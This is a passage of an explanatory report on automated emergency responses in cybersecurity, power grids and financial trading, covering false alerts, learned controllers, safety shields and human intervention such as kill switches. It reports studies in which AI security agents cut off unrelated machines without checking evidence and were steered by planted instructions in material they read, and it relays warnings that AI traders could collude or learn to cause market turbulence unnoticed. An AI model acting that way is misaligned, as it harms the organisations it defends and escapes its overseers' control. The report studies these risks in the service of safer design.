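Customers may authorise all this without realising it. Microsoft recommends full automation, but even under the "semi" settings, which require approval for other repairs, attack disruption acts without it. A customer who wants to opt out altogether has to open a support case.

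### Ten hostile events in a million

Attacks are a tiny share of the events on a network, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's systems record one million events a day, ten of them hostile. A detector that catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about ten true alerts (10 × 0.99) and 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001), so only about 1% of its alerts would be true. If every alert isolated a different machine, the company would cut off about a hundred healthy machines for each compromised one.

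Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using an example of one million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to intrusions. For two-thirds of its alerts to be true, even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records, while the number of intrusions was unlikely to grow as quickly.

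Real networks can be even more lopsided. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day at a US supercomputing centre with nine security staff. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched suspicious activity that had a legitimate business reason. To avoid benign triggers, a system needs to know what the organisation's staff are doing and why.

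The centre also had missed triggers. Of the 11 successful attacks in the period, four were invisible to the network alerts.

### What a second check adds

A company can reduce false isolations by requiring confirmation from a second check, or by acting only on the clearest cases. The table shows the effect of both methods on the million events above. The strict detector is hypothetical and catches 60% of hostile events while wrongly flagging one harmless event in a million.

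| Rule for acting | Hostile events contained per day | Harmless events contained per day | Share of actions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two equally good, independent detectors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Two detectors, but 10% of false alerts fool both | 9.8 | 101 | 9% |
| One strict detector | 6 | 1 | 86% |

Adding an independent second check is by far the best option, since it removes almost all the false alerts and misses almost no additional attacks. The strict detector leaves four hostile events a day for people to find. But a second detector loses most of its value if it shares even a tenth of the first one's errors. The relays in Section 4 had a similar problem because they shared a flawed rule. QNET's two alerts came from the same computer in the same second and responded to much the same activity, so they were probably not independent. To reach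 99% precision on this traffic, a system that caught 99% of attacks could wrongly flag only one harmless event in ten million.

*SecODD* (2026), a paper on setting limits for autonomous cyber-defence, describes a hypothetical false alarm. Staff are moving data in an approved migration, which renames files in bulk on an important server. An AI agent mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, so customers lose a service. A second detector that counted changed files would make the same mistake, but checking the calendar of planned changes would reveal it. The paper's remedies include requiring two independent signs of ransomware, reducing the agent's authority when it has no information about planned changes, and suspending that authority after repeated errors on the same class of machine.

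### Turning the defence against its owner

An attacker can also cause false alerts on purpose. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords stops people from guessing passwords, but it also lets anyone who knows a user name lock out its owner by entering wrong ones. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes a general form of this attack. If an attacker can produce the signs that a system treats as strong evidence of an intrusion, the system's own response will shut the company out.

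Raising the confidence threshold does little to stop an attacker from triggering an isolation deliberately, because the attacker imitates the evidence needed to meet it. Requiring evidence that an outsider can't easily produce helps more. The attacker also chooses the target and the moment, so while an accidental isolation usually hits an ordinary laptop, a deliberate one could cut off the payroll system on payday, or the administrators who would have to undo it. The average damage from past false triggers is therefore a poor guide to the damage from a deliberate one.

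For this reason Enriquez recommends limits on what the defence may do, including special safeguards for privileged accounts.

### Exclusions, caps and expiry

The simplest limit is a list of machines and accounts that the system may never contain. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to set up this list but advises against using it, because it weakens protection. An excluded server is also a good place for an intruder to hide. A compromise is to contain important machines only in part. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes this option for servers that the rest of the network depends on, such as those that check passwords. Defender blocks only some of each server's functions, depending on its role.

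Exclusions also tend to pile up. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. An exclusion was just as likely to survive when its rule was the only one in the collection that covered an attack technique. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64% would apply to any program whose author picked a suitable file name.

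These exclusions silence alerts and do not exempt machines from isolation, but lists of exempt machines probably grow for the same reason. Someone adds an entry after a disruptive false trigger, and nobody is responsible for removing it later. An expiry date on each entry would force someone to reconsider it.

A cap on isolations per hour limits the damage from accidental and deliberate false triggers. With a cap of ten an hour, the single detector above would isolate at most 240 healthy machines a day instead of 1,000. But if ransomware reached 200 machines in an hour, the cap would allow at most ten of them to be isolated in that hour. Reaching the cap should therefore alert a person who can raise it.

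If isolation ends automatically after a set time, a machine isolated by mistake will be reconnected even if nobody notices the error. But a real intruder will also regain access if nobody has cleaned the machine by then. If isolation lasted eight hours (an invented figure) and began on a Friday evening, a company without weekend staff would have the infected machine back on its network by Saturday morning. The isolation period therefore has to be longer than the slowest review takes.

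Users can also end containment early. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders on a practice network and found that users turned machines back on after the defender had turned them off. Telling people why their computer has stopped working makes this less likely. According to iTnews, Microsoft Defender notifies Windows users when it isolates their machine, but not macOS or Linux users.

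### Why industrial networks are different

Factories, power stations and pipelines depend on operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. Suppose one controller measures the level in a tank and sends the readings over the network to another controller, which runs the pump. If a security system isolates the first controller, the second stops receiving the readings. Depending on its program, it may keep pumping until the tank overflows, or stop the pump and halt everything downstream.

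In the first example in Section 1, a false trigger did so little harm that acting was worthwhile even if only 1% of triggers were real. That may be realistic for a laptop. If a mistaken isolation does as much harm as a correct one prevents, at least half the alerts must be real for automatic isolation to be worthwhile, even if isolation is the right response to every real intrusion. Isolation is also more likely to be the wrong response in an industrial network, because a controller that an intruder has already reprogrammed will keep running the altered program after it is disconnected, and operators can no longer correct it remotely.

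The *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, says that restarting a machine is an ordinary response in an office network but may be unacceptable in a plant, because the process has to keep running. Many plants therefore use passive sensors, which read a copy of the network traffic and alert a person but cannot block anything.

Official advice on AI is cautious for the same reasons. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. It says operators should know how many false positives to expect relative to true positives, and should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.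 They should preferably send data out of the plant for analysis instead of giving an AI system permanent access. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

The principles are voluntary and do not rule out automatic containment. CISA mentions autonomous defence of both office and industrial systems, but lists it under business networks, several layers away from the controllers. If a system only watches and does not block, an intruder can do damage while a person reads the alert. For many plants, the best automatic action may be to cut the link to the office network and leave the controllers connected to each other. This works only if the plant can run without that link, which its owner has to test beforehand.

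### Colonial Pipeline: people stop the process

Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down in May 2021 without any automatic rule. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. By 6:10 a.m. staff had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that staff had done this to keep the malicious software from reaching the computers that controlled the pipeline. Investigators later found no evidence that it had reached them.

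The decision was reasonable, because nobody could have found out that morning how far the intruders had got. But it was as blunt as an automatic isolation would have been and much harder to reverse. Stopping the pipeline took minutes, but the restart did not begin until 12 May, after drivers had emptied filling stations in several states. The federal pipeline safety regulator later proposed a fine of almost $1 million, partly because it thought Colonial had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting by hand.

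The Colonial attack also supports automatic containment in the office network. The intruders first logged in on 29 April, through an old remote-access account that required only a password. If a system had contained them at any point in the following eight days, the staff would not have faced the choice about the pipeline. However, a login with a valid password is a weak trigger, so such a system might not have acted until the intruders did something more conspicuous.

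### Fast attacks and AI agents

QNET's isolation took about two minutes, which would have been fast enough to stop the average intruder in Section 1 from reaching a second system, but not the fastest one. In November 2021, an intruder got into a database server at the supercomputing centre at 3:42 a.m. and was downloading files to it by 3:44. The centre detected about two-thirds of the successful attacks against it on the day they happened, which is respectable for people but too slow to stop an attack like that.

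Attacks are also getting cheaper. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents wrote more than 40 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security hole) for roughly $30 to $50 of computing. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a July review, found no research yet showing that defences keep pace with autonomous attackers under comparable conditions.

AI agents might help with benign triggers in particular, because they can look up the circumstances of an alert as an analyst would. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), agents investigated 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, by searching the logs of a recorded network. Under five common designs, the agents missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, often because they took an empty search result as a reason to close the case. Having an agent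 review its own work made the results worse. With one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

The researchers' own design splits the work among three agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

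The test was easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed rule that passed on every alert of those two types would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Attacks also made up 18% of the sample, compared with 0.01% at the supercomputing centre. The published scores imply that the new design wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, a centre with 100,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, would get about 1,200 false ones a day. That would still save its analysts a lot of reading, but so many false alerts would make the design a very poor basis for isolating machines.

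*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised false alerts almost perfectly, but the two test sets had only 100 and 35 alerts, and attacks made up a far larger share of them than of real traffic.

Barnes tested agents in 40 simulated attacks. In each, an agent had 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate machines, block web domains or reset accounts while the attacker kept advancing.

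| Model | Attacks in which it contained anything | Attacks in which it contained something wrongly | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

When they acted, all four models identified the real threat, but they also cut off things unrelated to it. Three of the four usually acted without first checking trustworthy evidence about the target. Attackers could also influence the agents' actions by planting moderately well-disguised instructions in the material the agents had to read, which is another form of Enriquez's attack. This worked in 15 to 25% of the simulations. Newer models have since replaced all four, and Barnes did not test human analysts on the same cases, so we can't tell much from these figures about whether today's agents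 are better or worse than people.

Designers can also give an agent much less power. In *PocketAgents* (2026), each agent investigates one type of attack and can only propose blocking a network address. Ordinary software checks the agent's report and the proposed target before carrying out the block. Of 18 test runs, 13 ended in containment, four in a malformed report and one in a valid decision not to act. A malformed report leaves the threat uncontained, but the software records where the process failed, so a person can take over from there.

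## Learned controllers and AI agents in emergencies

A fixed rule can do harm in an emergency it wasn't designed for because it can take only one action. An AI system could choose among several, so in principle it might have recognised that Spain's grid needed shunt reactors more than load shedding. Researchers have tested this idea almost entirely in simulations, and mostly on harder versions of familiar emergencies rather than on new kinds.

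### Three jobs for an AI

An AI can respond to an emergency itself, adjust or block a fixed rule, or advise an operator who then decides. An AI that acts itself is called a learned controller if its behaviour comes from training rather than from thresholds that an engineer wrote down. The table imagines each arrangement in Spain on 28 April 2025:

| Arrangement | What the AI might have done | Time it would have had |
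|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Connected idle reactors as the voltage rose | Just over a minute, from the start of the final rise to load shedding |
| AI that adjusts a fixed rule | Lengthened the delay on plants' high-voltage relays, where the equipment allowed it | About ten minutes, from the end of the second swing |
| AI that advises | Warned operators that they might soon need the reactors they had disconnected | About ten minutes |

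An adviser is the least risky of the three, but it only helps if the operator has time to act. It would have been more useful in Ohio in 2003, where operators went a long time without knowing which lines they had lost. A separate problem is that people may trust automated advice too much or too little.

### Training by trial and reward

Most learned controllers for grids come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the program receives the state of the grid, such as the load on each line and the output of each generator. It chooses an action, the simulator calculates the result, and the program receives a reward or a penalty. Training adjusts the program to increase the expected value of

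*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.99, a blackout 200 steps away counts for about 13% of one that happens now.

Training a controller to maximise its average score can leave it poorly prepared for rare disasters. Suppose running power lines closer to their limits earns one extra point in every ordinary run but loses 1,000 points in an emergency that occurs once in 10,000 runs. The average gain is still about 0.9 points, so training reinforces the risky habit. Designers can make emergencies more frequent in the simulator or penalise them more heavily, but they can do this only for emergencies they have thought of.

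The simulator can also be wrong. The models of South Australia's wind farms left out the limit on repeated voltage dips, so a controller trained on them would have learned nothing about it.

### How learned controllers did in tests

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained controllers on a small simulated grid and then disconnected a line at the start of each test run. Some controllers had a "shield", a fixed check that blocks an action if a quick simulation predicts an overload. The most elaborate controller also had two layers, one to choose a goal and one to carry it out.

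| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two layers, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The plain controller had survived an average of 164 steps when there was no outage, so the emergency exposed a weakness. The two-layer design overcame it, but Malik did not compare that design with a fixed rule or with doing nothing, and a simple rule might have done as well.

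Malik also moved the controllers to a much larger grid without retraining them. Every version survived all 200 steps, including the plain one and one that the appendix describes as choosing actions at random behind the shield. Since random actions were enough to pass, the test provides little evidence of skill in an emergency. Malik nevertheless concludes that plain reinforcement learning is insufficient. The paper also still contains a note to insert the charts.

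*PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, does include a fixed rule. In one task the controllers manage batteries, solar panels and flexible demand to keep local voltage within limits. The fixed rule is voltage droop, which sets a device's reactive power according to the voltage it measures. Under heavier loads than usual, the average number of steps with a voltage violation was:

| Controller | Steps in violation per run |
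|---|---|
| No control | 0.93 |
| Learned, with a constraint built into its training | 0.83 |
| Fixed droop rule | 0.33 |
| Best learned controllers | 0.23 |

The best learned controllers beat the rule, but the rule achieved six-sevenths of their improvement over no control. The controller trained with an explicit constraint did barely better than no control, so training a controller to respect a limit does not guarantee that it will do so under stress.

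The choice of reward can matter more than the learning method. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) compared two kinds of agent on 500 load patterns that were not in their training data. It rewarded one kind only for keeping lines within their limits and the other also for damping, which makes power swings die out faster. Only the agents with the broader reward used generators' voltage settings to improve damping, a method that grid operators also prefer. This is evidence that a learner can find a suitable strategy among several, but the designers had specified damping as a goal. Both kinds did better than a business-as-usual policy, but that policy was a weak baseline because it left most generators' output unchanged as demand varied.

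Better estimates of demand can help without any learning. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), correcting noisy estimates kept a simulated grid running substantially longer under the same hand-written rule. Engineers can also make the rule itself more flexible. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) uses mathematical optimisation to develop adaptive load shedding, which adjusts its settings to how far and how fast the frequency falls. That would help when a fixed scheme sheds too little, but not in an emergency like Spain's.

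The unfamiliar conditions in these experiments were heavier loads, noisier data or a lost line. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) likewise tests its controller on single-line faults, which planners already prepare for, in a simplified model of the UK grid. A more relevant test would be to train a controller on generation shortages and then expose it to a cascade of trips caused by high voltage. The controller would be able to use both load shedding and reactors, and ordinary load-shedding relays would be tested on the same cascade for comparison.

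### An AI that holds back a reflex

In *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating*, Papageorgiou, Giannopoulos and Spantideas (2025) propose an AI that controls how readily a microgrid's other protection systems act. A microgrid is a local network with its own generators and storage that can run separately from the main grid. They took the idea from the startle reflex. People flinch less at a loud noise if a faint one comes just before it, but under some conditions the faint noise makes them flinch more.

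In the microgrid, a small disturbance such as a brief voltage dip plays the part of the faint noise. Software measures its size, length and shape, and a trained classifier labels it as harmless or as an early sign of a serious fault. The system then multiplies the strength of the protective response by a factor *g*:

| Classifier's finding | Factor | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | *g* < 1 | Higher trip thresholds, longer delays, less sensitive load shedding |
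| Uncertain | *g* = 1 | No change |
| Early sign of a fault | *g* > 1 | Shorter delays, breakers made ready, batteries started early |

After each event, the system checks whether the outcome was good and adjusts the classifier. If the classifier fails, the basic voltage and frequency controls keep working, and fast protection still enforces fixed safety limits.

The design is only a concept. Papageorgiou and colleagues report no simulation of it and leave tests with real-time simulators and physical hardware to future work.

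By its designers' own description, the classifier takes seconds to minutes to decide, while fast protection acts within milliseconds to seconds. The classifier therefore cannot stop a trip that is already under way. It has to change the settings after an early sign, which could work in some cases. In Virginia in July 2024, about 15 seconds passed between the second voltage dip and the third, when most of the data centres disconnected from the grid. A fast classifier that recognised a reclosing sequence might have raised the limit on dips in time. This approach would not help with a fault that comes without warning.

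A classifier that blocks false triggers of an automated response also blocks some correct ones. Suppose a relay would trip falsely 20 times a year and correctly once. A classifier that blocks 90% of the false trips and 5% of the correct ones prevents 18 false trips a year and causes one missed trip every 20 years. The classifier is worthwhile only if one missed trip does less harm than 360 false ones.

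The 5% is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the classifier wrongly blocks no more than 5% of necessary trips, engineers would need to see it handle about 60 real emergencies without a mistake, which would take about 60 years at one emergency a year. Simulated emergencies are quicker to collect, but they are based on the same engineers' idea of what an emergency looks like.

### Why AI traders might act alike

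In markets, the main concern is that many AI systems will make the same choice. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), trading firms may come to rely on a few suppliers' models, the same data or very similar designs, and so build up similar positions. When prices then fall, firms that have borrowed to invest must sell together, each ignoring the effect of its sales on the others. Portfolio insurers also sold together as prices fell in 1987, using far simpler rules.

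The Bank also identifies a danger that portfolio insurance did not pose. An autonomous system that profits from turbulent markets could learn to cause turbulence without its owner intending or noticing it.

The speed of AI agents could make a crisis worse. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents might move bank deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He was also concerned about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data.

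It takes some mathematics to see why having more traders does not solve the problem. Suppose each of *N* traders makes errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is *ρ*. Their average error is then as large as that of

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

independent traders. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how far their choices still moved together after allowing for the gap between price and true value. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.48.

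| Number of traders | Equivalent number if *ρ* = 0 | If *ρ* = 0.1 | If *ρ* = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.1 |

At that correlation, a thousand AI traders would cancel each other's errors little better than two independent ones. A study cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found even less variety in a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

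Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models behaved more alike, while models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Their 21 comparisons all come from the same seven models, so the statistics overstate the certainty of the trend with capability, and the study could have missed a modest company effect.

### A market that believes the wrong story

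The same researchers then built a simulated market with a single asset. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Every AI trader received a noisy signal of that value, while the other traders bought and sold at random. As AI traders replaced random ones, prices followed the true value more closely, so acting alike did no harm while the AI traders were right.

In another version, every AI trader read eight comments each round, all claiming the signal was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The three models moved the price in the right direction 42%, 54% and 68% of the time, compared with 100% when they read ordinary, mixed comments.

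The experiment shows how a shared error can overwhelm a market, but it exaggerates how easily such an error arises. The comments told the traders to use the lower value, so the test partly measured whether the models follow instructions hidden in the text they read, as in the attacks on security agents in Section 8. Real commentators rarely agree so completely, and no real trader receives a signal of an asset's true value. The researchers ran each condition only three times. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, treats such simulations as a way to generate hypotheses and notes that nobody has studied the effect of many AI traders on a market at scale.

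Electricity markets may face the same problem. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a smart grid in which power-trading AI agents herd and make the market volatile. The scenario is imagined and not backed by measurements.

### Could varied models steady a market?

There are good replies to this argument. The Bank of England notes that AI could help firms manage risk, so that a sudden fall in prices forces fewer of them to sell. Investment managers could also use it to tailor strategies to each client, which would make managers' trades less alike.

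Some experiments also suggest that AI traders are less inclined than people to follow a crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment in which each participant receives a private clue about an asset and can see what earlier participants did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports the results:

| | Language models | Finance professionals |
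|---|---|---|
| Followed their own clue | 61–97% of the time | 46–51% |
| Decisions in which participants ignored their clues and followed others | 0–9% | About 20% |

This does not contradict Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee gave each participant a different clue, so independent judgement produced different trades. In a crisis most traders read the same news, and models that reason alike can all sell without copying anyone. Models may also defer to sources other than the crowd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings in their instructions, and it says nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

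Buying models from different companies is probably a weak remedy. In Ross and colleagues' theory, it removes the errors that come from shared training within one model family but not those that come from shared information. Variety in what traders want is likely to help more. A pension fund with no debts can buy during a panic while an indebted fund has to sell, even if both use the same model.

### A limit the controller cannot cross

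The usual safeguard is a fixed safety layer between the AI and the equipment. Malik's shield simulates each proposed action to calculate the load on every line one step later. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and does nothing instead. The check does not depend on what the AI has learned, so it still applies in emergencies that were missing from the AI's training.

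The guarantee covers only the quantity the shield checks, only one step ahead, and only if the simulation is accurate. An action that loads a line to 97% passes, but if demand then grows by 5%, the line will be at about 102%. The shield also cannot guarantee that a safe action exists. In Malik's outage test, peak loading still averaged 114% with the shield in place, because a lost line can overload others before the controller acts. Doing nothing does not relieve those lines, and the shield cannot make the controller choose an action that does.

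The people who write a safety limit decide which dangers it covers. Malik's shield checks for overloaded lines and cut-off parts of the grid, but not for high voltage. On the Spanish grid, it could have approved load shedding, which reduces the flow through the lines, while the voltage kept rising. Even if the AI had learned more than its designers knew, its safety layer would have had the same design basis as an ordinary fixed rule.

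A limit can also block the right action. In Ohio in 2003, one heavily overloaded line stayed in service for 20 minutes. A controller might be right to allow such an overload for a few minutes while it prevents a larger collapse, but a strict shield would forbid it. Loosening the limits reduces protection, but the tighter they are, the more a learned controller behaves like the rule it replaced. Engineers can ease this trade-off by making limits depend on how long an overload lasts, but they still have to foresee the exceptions.

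A learned controller is also limited by its list of actions. According to the appendix, Malik's controllers could only disconnect a line or do nothing, so no amount of training would have led them to connect a reactor.

In markets, trading halts and price bands already act as safety layers around AI traders. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asks whether markets also need "kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. If AI traders are also the main buyers, stopping them all could create the kind of gap in buy orders that allowed shares to trade for a cent in May 2010, unless the exchange stopped everyone else too.

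*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that regulators put guardrails in the instructions given to AI traders. Instructions are easier to change than exchange rules, but a model may not follow them, and giving every trader the same instructions could make the traders act even more alike. The economist Markus Brunnermeier argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that people may be unable to predict how AI agents will act, and he proposes separate markets that preserve a human fallback. Separate markets would keep some buyers outside any error the AI agents share, but would also split buyers between markets in ordinary times.

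### What is in live use in late 2026

AI is already common in trading, but mostly in supporting roles:

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Established AI methods that improve price predictions for trading algorithms | Live |
| Neural networks in trading | Live in some firms, mostly within fixed rules and with a person involved |
| AI agents that trade on their own | Mostly experiments |
| Exchanges' trading halts and price bands | Live, with fixed formulas |
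| Learned controllers for grid emergencies | Simulation |
| AI that gates protective reflexes in a microgrid | Concept |

The Bank of England's 2025 report says neural networks can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike their training data, which is one reason firms hesitate to let them trade alone. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

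These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but later statements are consistent with them. In April 2026, Breeden told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Breeden expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. By June, trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of what makes AI agents herd.

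In November 2026, human traders still considered AI traders "a long way off" (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an interest in saying so, but they also cited the danger of rogue agents. The same month, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous traders could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall was describing what could happen if such traders spread, so his warning is compatible with the human traders' view.

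Grid operators are further from handing emergencies to a learned controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) says deployment remains difficult because controllers must meet safety constraints and perform well in rare, critical events. Malik also describes real-world use as limited. Security software has gone furthest, since products such as Microsoft Defender already isolate machines automatically.

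Supervisors may find it hard to notice when AI traders begin to act together. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that almost all existing studies record agents' behaviour within one firm or in a simulated market, and that none records coordination between firms in a live market.

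## Human intervention: Knight Capital in 2012, operator studies and the law

Trading firms that use neural networks mostly keep a person involved, and the owners of fixed rules also rely on people when a rule goes wrong. How much those people can do depends largely on how fast the automated response acts.

### Where a person can step in

A person can approve an action before the system takes it, or veto it within a set time. Once the action is under way, someone can stop it midway or release it later. People can also change the rule between crises, however fast the response is. The other forms of intervention need time during the crisis itself:

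| Response | Time before it acts | Approve or veto | Stop midway | Release afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | 0.3 seconds | No | No | Yes |
| Diverting a flood attack | Seconds | No | Yes, if the command gets through | Yes |
| Isolating a computer (QNET) | About two minutes | Only if someone is already watching | Yes | Yes |
| Relieving a power line that may overload tomorrow | Hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

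Approval and veto differ in what happens if nobody answers. Suppose a trigger goes off 100 times, 90 of them rightly. The person on duty reaches a decision in time in half the cases, and always decides correctly:

| Rule | Right actions carried out, out of 90 | Wrong actions carried out, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No person involved | 90 | 10 |
| Action needs approval | 45 | 0 |
| Action goes ahead unless vetoed | 90 | 5 |

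A veto is better than an approval rule if missing a real emergency is the worse error, as it generally is for automatic grid schemes. But waiting for a veto also delays the 90 right actions, and if nobody ever answers in time, the veto adds only that delay.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered. The trading went on for about 45 minutes, although staff were at their desks, could see that something was wrong and had the power to stop it. The case is evidence about human intervention but not about triggers or design bases, because the software was a faulty trading system and was not responding to a crisis.

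The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending small orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg.

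In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had formerly switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter to stop it. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

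Staff had a warning before this happened. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring tool did not display that limit or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly trace the new ones.

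The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and new orders started Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first guess when trouble starts on the day of a new release, but it was the wrong response here because the fault was in the old code.

Knight's staff could have stopped the router without diagnosing the fault. According to the SEC, the firm had no procedures for when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight lost about $10 million per minute of unwanted trading. If staff had seen even a 10% chance of a fault that large, ten more minutes of diagnosis with the router connected would have had an expected cost of $10 million. The router handled roughly 1% of US share trading, so switching it off would have inconvenienced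 customers but hardly affected the market. Staff could not see the loss rate at the time, which is a good reason to decide beforehand what size of unexplained position justifies a stop.

### Limits and kill switches

A pre-trade limit checks each order before it leaves the broker and blocks any that would take the firm past a set exposure. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring such limits, and the rule applied to Knight by the time of the accident. It also requires brokers to block orders that look wrong in price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. Knight had limits for some trading groups, but it had not linked the account involved to any control that could stop orders.

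A working link would have acted far sooner than the staff could. Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. If the positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

A kill switch cuts a trading system off from the market or cancels its outstanding orders. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note on the case, lists as one lesson that brokers need controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally. EU rules on algorithmic trading require a "kill functionality" that lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. A kill switch does not reverse trades that have already happened, so if someone at Knight had pressed one after ten minutes, the firm would still have had to sell the unwanted shares it had bought by then.

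Pre-trade limits are standing automated responses too, and they can also be wrong for a particular crisis. A limit that suits an ordinary day may stop a firm from buying during a crash, when the market is short of buyers. A person should therefore be able to raise the limit, preferably someone other than the trader whose orders it blocked.

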